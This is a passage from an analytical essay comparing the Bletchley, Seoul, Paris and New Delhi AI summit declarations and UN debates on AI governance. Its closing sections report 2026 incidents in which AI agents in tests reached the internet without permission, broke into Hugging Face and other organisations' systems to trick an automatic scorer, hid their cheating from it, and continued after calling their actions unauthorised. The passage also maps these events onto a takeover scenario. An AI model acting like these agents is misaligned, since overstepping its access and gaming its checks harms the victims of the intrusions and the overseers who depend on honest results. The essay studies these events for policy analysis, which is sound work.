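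The declaration offers more on access. Governments recognised that countries need affordable computing and internet connections to develop AI, and they took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI meant to help with this. A shortage of computing power puts poor countries at a disadvantage, and the earlier summits had given it less attention. But it is a different problem from a faulty welfare system, since cheaper AI could help a government detect benefits fraud and also lead it to wrongly accuse families more quickly.

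The summit also drew investment pledges, which Nolan puts at $200 billion. India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, though India, as host, had an incentive to report a high total.

The India summit's declaration included little of what either camp had asked for after Paris. Amodei had wanted the summit to focus on AI's risks, the economic transition and the need for democracies to keep their lead. He got a workforce playbook and voluntary principles on retraining, which at least address the economic transition. The declaration included nothing of Tegmark's call for decisive action to keep AI secure and controllable, or of Access Now's call for future summits to centre human rights and give priority to the people AI affects most.

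Britain's decision to sign is hard to reconcile with its refusal the year before, since the New Delhi declaration contains less on both national security and global governance than British ministers had wanted in Paris. Perhaps they thought a declaration about development did not need to cover those subjects. The American signature is easier to understand, because the declaration contains nothing on existential risk or the United Nations, and on the environment it covers only AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. A text written to meet the conditions that the Times had reported a year earlier might have looked much the same, though India may simply have wanted one that everyone would sign.

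### The four declarations compared

The Seoul column combines what leaders and ministers signed. "None" means the subject is missing from the declaration, though people may have discussed it at the summit.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries (leaders) and 27 (ministers), plus the EU | About 60 countries, plus the EU and African Union | 87 countries, plus the EU and IFAD |
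| Catastrophe | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | None | None |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Deception, evading oversight, self-copying | None | None |
| Discrimination and rights | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy | Human rights, privacy, vulnerable groups | Human rights, inclusivity | None |
| Jobs | Employment, as an area where AI brings risks | Retraining; protecting employees' rights and safety | A main priority | Retraining and workforce skills |
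| Access for poorer countries | Help with building capacity | Research, training and a part in governance | A main priority | The main subject |

Attention to rights and extreme risk both declined, though rights declined more slowly, while the last two rows grew with retraining and access. This suggests that present harms were not displacing catastrophic risk, since the fourth row would then have grown as the second and third shrank.

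The number of signatories also rose as the text became less specific. Galissaire, who knows how diplomats draft such documents, told Davies that a large group of countries tends to settle on "the smallest common denominator". That tendency would remove a clause on facial recognition as easily as one on AI escaping human control.

### A scientific report with fewer readers at each summit

Before the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version of the scientific study that governments had backed at Bletchley. The full study, titled International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and a second edition came out in 2026.

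The 2025 edition covered both kinds of danger and grouped bias with loss of control, as ways an AI system can malfunction. The 2026 edition dropped bias and several other present harms, but it kept sexual deepfakes, fraud and cyberattacks, which are also present harms, along with biological weapons and loss of control. A delegate who relied only on the 2026 edition would learn about criminals who misuse AI but very little about, for example, a welfare office that uses AI and misjudges people as a result.

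Ministers in Seoul noted the interim version of the report and resolved to work together on later editions. Leaders went further, saying they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align" their policies where appropriate. The full report had just come out when the Paris summit met, and the organisers gave the discussion of it "a back room", in Ó hÉigeartaigh's words. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report.

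Governments could still use it at home. Within two weeks of the Paris summit, the British government cited the 2025 edition in Parliament while defending its recently renamed testing institute. It used the edition to argue that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### The British and American institutes change their names

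Three days after the Paris summit closed, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. A new team there would work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse of AI, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

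Kyle presented this as no change. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the staff were scientists who were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In a statement published by the UK Parliament, he said the new name reflected priorities they had "always focussed on". His claim of continuity is hard to reconcile with the government's original plans for the institute, which included tests for bias. Kyle could reply that the institute only ever measured bias in models and never ruled on what counts as discrimination, but then there was no need to announce that it would not focus on bias.

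In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle worried that "a whole range of harms" would go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether the government had any other plan for them. The change prioritised harms caused by criminals over harms caused by employers or government departments. Since much of the crime people commit with AI is a present harm, the change did not favour extreme risk over present harms in general.

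The AI Security Institute, which by 2026 was part of the Cabinet Office, still describes its mission as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI. At least one British government body therefore continued to address loss of control after the summit declarations no longer mentioned it.

On 3 June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence through rival countries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The "demonstrable" standard is hard to apply to loss of control, which nobody can fully demonstrate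 in advance.

It is less clear what work the American centre would stop doing. In MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" disguised as national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Unlike the British government, he did not single out work on bias to be dropped, but the centre's stated priorities left little room for it.

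### Three explanations for the change

The idea that present harms displaced extreme risk, the reverse of the usual distraction argument, can explain at most part of the Paris agenda. The organisers in Paris did treat extinction as science fiction, and some ethicists applauded the new direction. The signatories kept human rights in the declaration and dropped catastrophe. But most people who work on present harms thought Paris had neglected those harms too, and a year later the New Delhi declaration left out human rights as well. The idea also fits Seoul poorly, because governments there added subjects and also wrote about loss of control in more detail.

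Another possibility is that each host pursued its own interests. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety. Macron used his summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI, according to CSIS, and he had cheap nuclear electricity to sell to data centres. India wanted to attract investment and speak for poorer countries. This explains well why the summits differed so much in tone and subject, but not why the British and American governments changed their own institutes in the months after Paris, when neither was hosting a summit.

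Investment and rivalry may have displaced both concerns. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) interpreted the Paris summit this way at the time. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken Western firms' confidence with a cheap and capable model, and the new Trump administration had already rescinded its predecessor's safety policies. Tasioulas and colleagues noted that the EU abandoned its planned law on AI liability, which would have helped people claim compensation for harm. If the Times report was accurate, the American government objected to existential risk, which matters most to one camp, and to environmental damage, which matters more to the other. Competition between the two camps would not explain both objections.

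The third explanation fits the evidence best, but the second is also needed to explain why India's summit looked so different from France's. The two are hard to separate because a host that courts investors is also taking part in the race. A version of the Paris statement leaked before the summit, but a full set of the negotiators' earlier drafts would help by showing who removed what.

Rivalry between governments displaced some dangers more than others. American officials kept testing whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and British officials added crime to the list. Competing governments still have reasons to study threats to their own security, but discrimination is not such a threat, and in 2025 many governments did not yet see loss of control as one.

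### After New Delhi

The Bletchley signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and the leaders in Seoul named France as the next host. The New Delhi declaration does not mention another summit, but Switzerland plans to hold one in Geneva in 2027.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against restoring Bletchley's goals to such a broad meeting. He thought combining extreme risk, economic growth and social harm in one summit would increase tension between the people who care about each, and produce a weak text on all of them. He preferred separate talks on the security risks of the most advanced models, among the few countries able to build them. He seems to have been too pessimistic about combining subjects, since ministers in Seoul did so in some detail. But they did it without China, and his proposal depends on China and the United States joining the same talks.

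## What do countries without leading AI companies want the United Nations to discuss?

Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed talks among the few countries able to build the most advanced models, which would leave out most of the world. At the United Nations (UN), where every country has a seat, governments without leading AI companies mostly want to discuss who gets computing power and skills, and who writes the rules. Some also want limits on extreme risk, and many have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons for years, a subject the summit series largely left out.

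### Two resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States led the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the July resolution, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Neither was binding, and both sponsors wanted the support of developing countries, which hold most of the Assembly's votes.

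That September the members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create a scientific panel on AI (Onmanorama, 2026). In August 2025 they set up the 40-expert panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, ties it to closing digital divides and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on matters such as poverty and health. Governments also confined both bodies to non-military AI, so they had favoured some dangers over others before the discussions began.

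### What governments discussed in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists its four themes as AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. Extreme risk fell mainly under the third theme, which also covered ordinary faults. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* also set aside three hours on the first day to discuss how to make AI benefit everyone.

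Before the meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is a rough measure, because it mixes rich and poor governments, and "safety" could mean anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to loss of control. But it suggests that many governments rank both extinction risk and present harms below capacity-building.

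UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, divides in computing and skills, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for countries to cooperate. Governments had left human rights out of the New Delhi declaration five months earlier. The list does not include loss of control or mention discrimination by name. Because it covers only areas of agreement, it does not show how long governments spent on either subject.

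The scientific panel gave extreme risk a larger place. In the summary of its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) spent three paragraphs on risks. One covers present harms, including AI-generated child abuse images, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots whose flattery researchers have linked to deaths. Another covers catastrophe, and warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The third is about the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries. The panel's eight headline findings have a different balance:

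| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| Concentration, unequal access, and what countries need to make AI useful | 4 |
| Difficulty of testing and governing advanced AI and AI agents | 2 |
| Erosion of shared facts | 1 |
| Human rights, including children's | 1 |

The co-chairs of the panel and the Dialogue also stressed different dangers when UN News interviewed them for Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, was most worried about an "information Armageddon" of lies. The Dialogue's co-chairs talked about countries being left behind. But Ressa also mentioned risks "to our species" in the announcement by the United Nations (2026).

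### Priorities in governments' own words

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments. The table gives six of them.

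| Government | Main point | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | A fund for building capacity; its cobalt matters to AI | "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" |
| South Africa | An African role in the rules; more processing of its minerals at home | "Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules" |
| Barbados | A say for every country | "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" |
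| India | National models and strategies | "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" |
| Nigeria | Benefits for health, schools and farming | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Pakistan | Taking calls for a slower pace seriously, with a condition | "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |

Much of this stems from the concentration of AI in two countries. According to the panel's figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The UN's trade and development body counts 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

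Language also excludes people, which matters to both camps. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test models in only a small fraction of them. The panel found that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A model that passes safety tests in English might therefore help someone commit fraud, or do something worse, in Swahili. The panel gives the example of an East African mobile-money scam, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not detect.

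These governments worry about dependence as much as exclusion. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice between American models that their owners control and Chinese models that anyone can download. According to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". Chatham House notes that Brazil is already trying to reduce its dependence through 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

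Surveillance and data labour do not appear in Jahangir and Hendrix's excerpts from the eleven statements. The excerpts are short, so the full statements may mention them, but it would not be surprising if they did not. A government that buys facial recognition has little reason to criticise it in New York, and one that wants technology jobs may not want to draw attention to data labellers' pay. Campaigners are more likely to raise these problems. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, from Geneva, asks governments to recognise that AI can reinforce inequalities within countries as well as between them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the governments that made the eleven statements as spokesmen for the present-harms camp.

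Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals in Geneva, which was for countries to agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Such incident reports could help both people concerned about extinction and people concerned about present harms.

### Is extinction a rich country's worry?

Kate Crawford suggested in 2016 that superintelligence looked like the biggest threat mainly to affluent white men. A similar argument applies to poor countries, where people die now of things that better medicine and harvests could prevent. AI might help with both, but rules against a speculative catastrophe could delay that help, and the countries that already have the technology would write those rules. Nigeria made the first half of this argument at the General Assembly, and Pakistan made the second.

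The strength of this argument depends partly on what a delay would cost, and estimates vary widely. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 0.4% a year, so a two-year delay would leave the economy less than 1% smaller than it would be without one. The World Bank thinks AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, provided they quickly fix their shortages of power, connectivity and skills. If the bank is right, even a short delay would be very expensive.

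Slowing the development of the most advanced models would also leave existing models in use. One of the panel's best examples from health care is AI that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because a network of clinics could already treat the patients. A village without such a clinic would gain little from a more powerful model.

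The main reply to the argument is that a global catastrophe would also harm countries that had no say in it. A virus designed with AI would cross borders, and the panel considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to cope. If the risk is real, decisions made in California and Beijing are exposing people in Barbados and Bangladesh to it. Those people have at least as much reason to demand a say in those decisions as in the price of computing.

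I would be wrong, though, to infer from this that poor countries should put extinction first.

Pakistan's position is essentially that of a health minister with a small budget. She can do far more about malaria than about a training run in another country. But she can still support a treaty on extreme risk, because she would give up little unless the treaty also restricted her country's access to AI.

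Some of the people pressing hardest for limits come from these regions. In September 2025, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. The organisers' examples included AI that copies itself, AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, so the call covered both extreme risk and present harms.

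Governments have been more cautious than the signatories of the red-lines call, who spoke only for themselves. Türkiye's president wants a UN convention on AI. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent testing of frontier models before release, with initial backing from 22 leaders, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. But six weeks before the red-lines deadline, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", The Daily Jagran (2026) reports.

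### China offers models and training

China has focused much of its AI diplomacy on access to the technology. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, as quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026).

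The offer meets a real need. The panel points out that a country that downloads a model can keep sensitive data at home, and that the developer cannot cut off its access. The offer also benefits China, which gains users for its technology, influence over technical standards and goodwill at the UN. Countries that accept it may still depend on foreign chips and on Chinese developers for the next model.

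Open models also create the most direct conflict between access and reducing extreme risk. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't see or stop what they do with it. That freedom would benefit a Kenyan start-up, but also someone trying to make a virus. The panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse of such models as "almost none".

The United States has an offer that rivals China's. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which Argentina and Costa Rica joined in June 2026. That month, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Neither country's offer is mainly about the dangers of AI, though security is one of eight areas in the action plan that Chinese officials released in Shanghai.

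### How the Security Council selects its dangers

The Security Council has 15 members and deals with threats to international peace. Its presidency changes every month, and the president can choose a subject for a special meeting. Britain called the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea followed in September 2025 and France in September 2026. All four are rich countries with AI companies of their own.

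| Meeting | Dangers that stood out |
|---|---|
| Security Council, July 2023 | AI as a "runaway horse" (China); censorship and repression (United States) |
| Security Council, September 2025 | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation |
| Geneva Dialogue, July 2026 | AI divides, harm to children, human rights |
| Security Council, 11 September 2026 | Terrorists' use of AI and drones |
| Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Loss of control, biological weapons, concentrated power |

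The 2023 remarks appear in ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, and Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes the meeting on terrorism.

The Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. It followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of systems that could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, badly managed, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*, 2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

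Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, disagreed. He said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry" of powerful AI between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he criticised "fear-based narratives". His company benefits when people use open models, but many developing countries made a similar complaint. The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the same meeting that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".

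Her speech shows that a forum only partly determines what people say there, but speakers do have to argue that their subject falls within its responsibilities. France justified the meeting by saying that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which brings it within the Council's responsibility for peace. That case would be hard to make for a faulty benefits system. In *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Britain's Ed Miliband spent most of his time on testing, transparency and resilience. He mentioned jobs and child protection mainly as topics for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027.

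UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed several of these meetings and stressed different concerns at each. At the Security Council in 2025, he warned against letting "killer robots" take control of warfare, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). In Geneva he proposed a child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries and renewable power for data centres, though he also raised autonomous weapons. Before the General Assembly in September 2026, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and inequality as "three existential threats". He may have changed his mind between meetings, but a simpler explanation is that he adapted his emphasis to each audience.

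The two leading AI powers disagreed about what these forums should do. White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fu called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons

Countries without leading AI companies have been among the strongest supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, but they decide by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in 2023, and West African governments did the same in Sierra Leone in 2024. That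 December, 166 countries in the General Assembly voted for further talks in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. American policy has made a treaty harder to reach. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 Trump ordered a revision of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

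Military AI raises concerns about both present harm and future catastrophe. The Lavender system was already in use in Gaza, and an AI error in a nuclear crisis could kill millions. On 24 November 2026 Pakistan told the Security Council that decisions to use nuclear weapons "must remain under human control" and that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems (Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). Pakistan has nuclear weapons itself, and a country with a small arsenal has particular reason to fear an attack that disables its weapons.

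### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and that people whose rights it violates can seek a remedy. These requirements address harms like those in the Dutch benefits scandal much more directly than anything governments agreed at the four summits. Countries have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty also excludes national defence, so it would not cover Israel's use of Lavender, even though Israel signed it.

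Countries outside Europe can also join. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but no African government did. An African country that joined now would accept rules it did not help write, which is what Wagner objected to at the Security Council.

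## Did the incidents of 2026 turn a hypothetical risk into an actual one?

Part of the risk became actual in 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, broke into computers that nobody had told them to touch, and their developer took days to notice. Nothing close to extinction has happened, and people disagree about how much the break-ins reveal about the risk of extinction. The disagreement spread well beyond the AI field in September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and critics replied that such warnings distract from present harms.

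### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to learn what the models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

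Agents that got stuck during a test found a way to leave messages for each other, then to reach the internet, and eventually to get into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most already had the right answer by cheating and expected the scorer to reject it. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their results.

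Some agents wrote down doubts as they worked. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. The agents also tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but Greenblatt found they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to catch this earlier. An agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team saw some of the activity that month, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI discovered the attack only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) as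 much as of security.

The outside check on this account was narrow. Greenblatt and two colleagues from the research group METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether its planned fixes would work. METR took no payment, but the public largely has to rely on OpenAI's account of the weeks before and after that period.

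Common Dreams mentions further hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

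### How far is a break-in from extinction?

AI agents have now taken unauthorised actions. These mostly fell short of a full loss of control, because OpenAI could end the tests once it understood what was happening. But the ability to stop a system is of limited use until people know they need to stop it. Some of the effects were also hard to reverse, since agents copied private data into a public dataset.

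The other three questions that separate actual from hypothetical dangers have fairly clear answers for break-ins of this kind. The break-ins will probably continue, since OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Existing systems caused the damage in July, which was limited to some private data, stolen credentials and a large repair job. All four questions now have the same answers for break-ins by AI agents as for ordinary cyberattacks, but the answers for extinction have not changed.

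The July attack does overlap with the takeover scenario that people who fear extinction describe:

| Step in the scenario | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Training leaves the system with the wrong goal | Probably; training had rewarded some cheating, and agents pursued a passing score by forbidden means |
| It gathers resources and resists shutdown | Agents gathered credentials and access to servers; OpenAI stopped them once it noticed |
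| It behaves well when it detects a test | The reverse; agents misbehaved while thinking about how to pass a test |
| It copies itself elsewhere and persuades people to help | Agents ran commands on outside servers, which is not the same as moving the model there |
| It takes over | No |

Dario Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

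Amodei's argument depends on abilities improving faster than alignment. OpenAI blamed training that rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to give up, and cooperative habits agents had learned elsewhere. It can change all of these, and if the changes work, a more capable group of agents might not behave as badly. But they may not work, because complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and reward hacking was already on the list of problems Amodei and his colleagues published in 2016. Even so, the damage in his example is financial. A hijacked internet could kill people by shutting down hospitals or power grids, but killing everyone would take several more steps. The attack is therefore better evidence of extreme risk than of extinction risk.

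Sceptics think the attack shows mainly that OpenAI was careless. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cites Melanie Mitchell's view that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, left the model a route to the internet and could have switched it off at any time. Two writers in *Breakthrough Journal* add that every prominent incident involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits. They see little evidence of agents acting "of their own volition".

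The point about carelessness is strong, because better security would probably have prevented this attack. The point about volition is much weaker, because the case for extinction risk requires only that an AI system pursue some goal by means its developers didn't intend, whether or not it has desires of its own. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agent still broke in. The fact that the models were being tested is not very reassuring either, because the takeover scenario begins on a company's own computers.

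How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if AI will one day escape control with catastrophic results than if it won't. Someone who gave that outcome a 5% chance before the attack started with odds of 5 to 95. If the outcome made an attack like this three times as likely, the odds become 15 to 95, or a probability of about 14%. If careless security made the attack nearly as likely either way, with a ratio of only 1.5, the probability rises to about 7%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the two sides differ over the ratio. Mitchell's point about security is in effect an argument for the lower one.

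Investigators of such incidents could obtain some of the missing evidence. METR wants them to ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. We would learn more about loss of control by answering the first question than by counting the agents involved again.

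### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. In interviews Coxon said the danger could rise sharply in 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research and each generation could build a stronger one. He said companies that feared this outcome were afraid to slow down because their rivals might not.

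Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him within hours. He estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but complains, fairly, that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number. The estimate is evidence of what Hubinger believes, and he knows more than most people about how poorly alignment methods work, but neither fact provides a calculation to support the number.

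Surveys don't settle the question. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher in one survey saw about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all". If he meant the survey Scott Alexander cites, its question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people could survive.

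On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies and countries to cooperate on this and to give outside observers a larger role (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Sam Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, though other chief executives were less supportive.

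President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. House Speaker Mike Johnson sent House members home to campaign for the midterm elections, although more than 100 Democrats had asked him to cancel the recess so they could work on AI safeguards. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of "existential risks to every aspect of our lives" and asked governments to regulate frontier models on the basis of human rights law. His appeal linked extinction risk and present harms more closely than most that month. The UN Security Council held its session on loss of control on 23 September.

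Six days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The administration likewise relies on companies to let intelligence agencies test frontier models before release, according to TVW. Outside auditors resemble the evaluators Amodei had asked for, but a company that fell behind its rivals could drop them without penalty.

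### Critics who reject the extinction claim

The flattest denial came in *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), which says that extinction is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". Readers could be just as suspicious of Messer's own promise of "the most magical age in human history".

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people could fight a hostile system with other AI systems of similar power. The July attack is weak evidence against the first claim, because some of the agents recognised that their actions were probably forbidden and continued, so understanding what people want does not guarantee acting on it. The second claim is harder to judge because it assumes that at least some powerful systems would continue to help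 people. Franzen is much more worried about people using AI to hurt each other, but he still supports international cooperation on AI security.

Yann LeCun also thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown. According to TVW, he considers "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger, because AI will come to mediate the information people receive.

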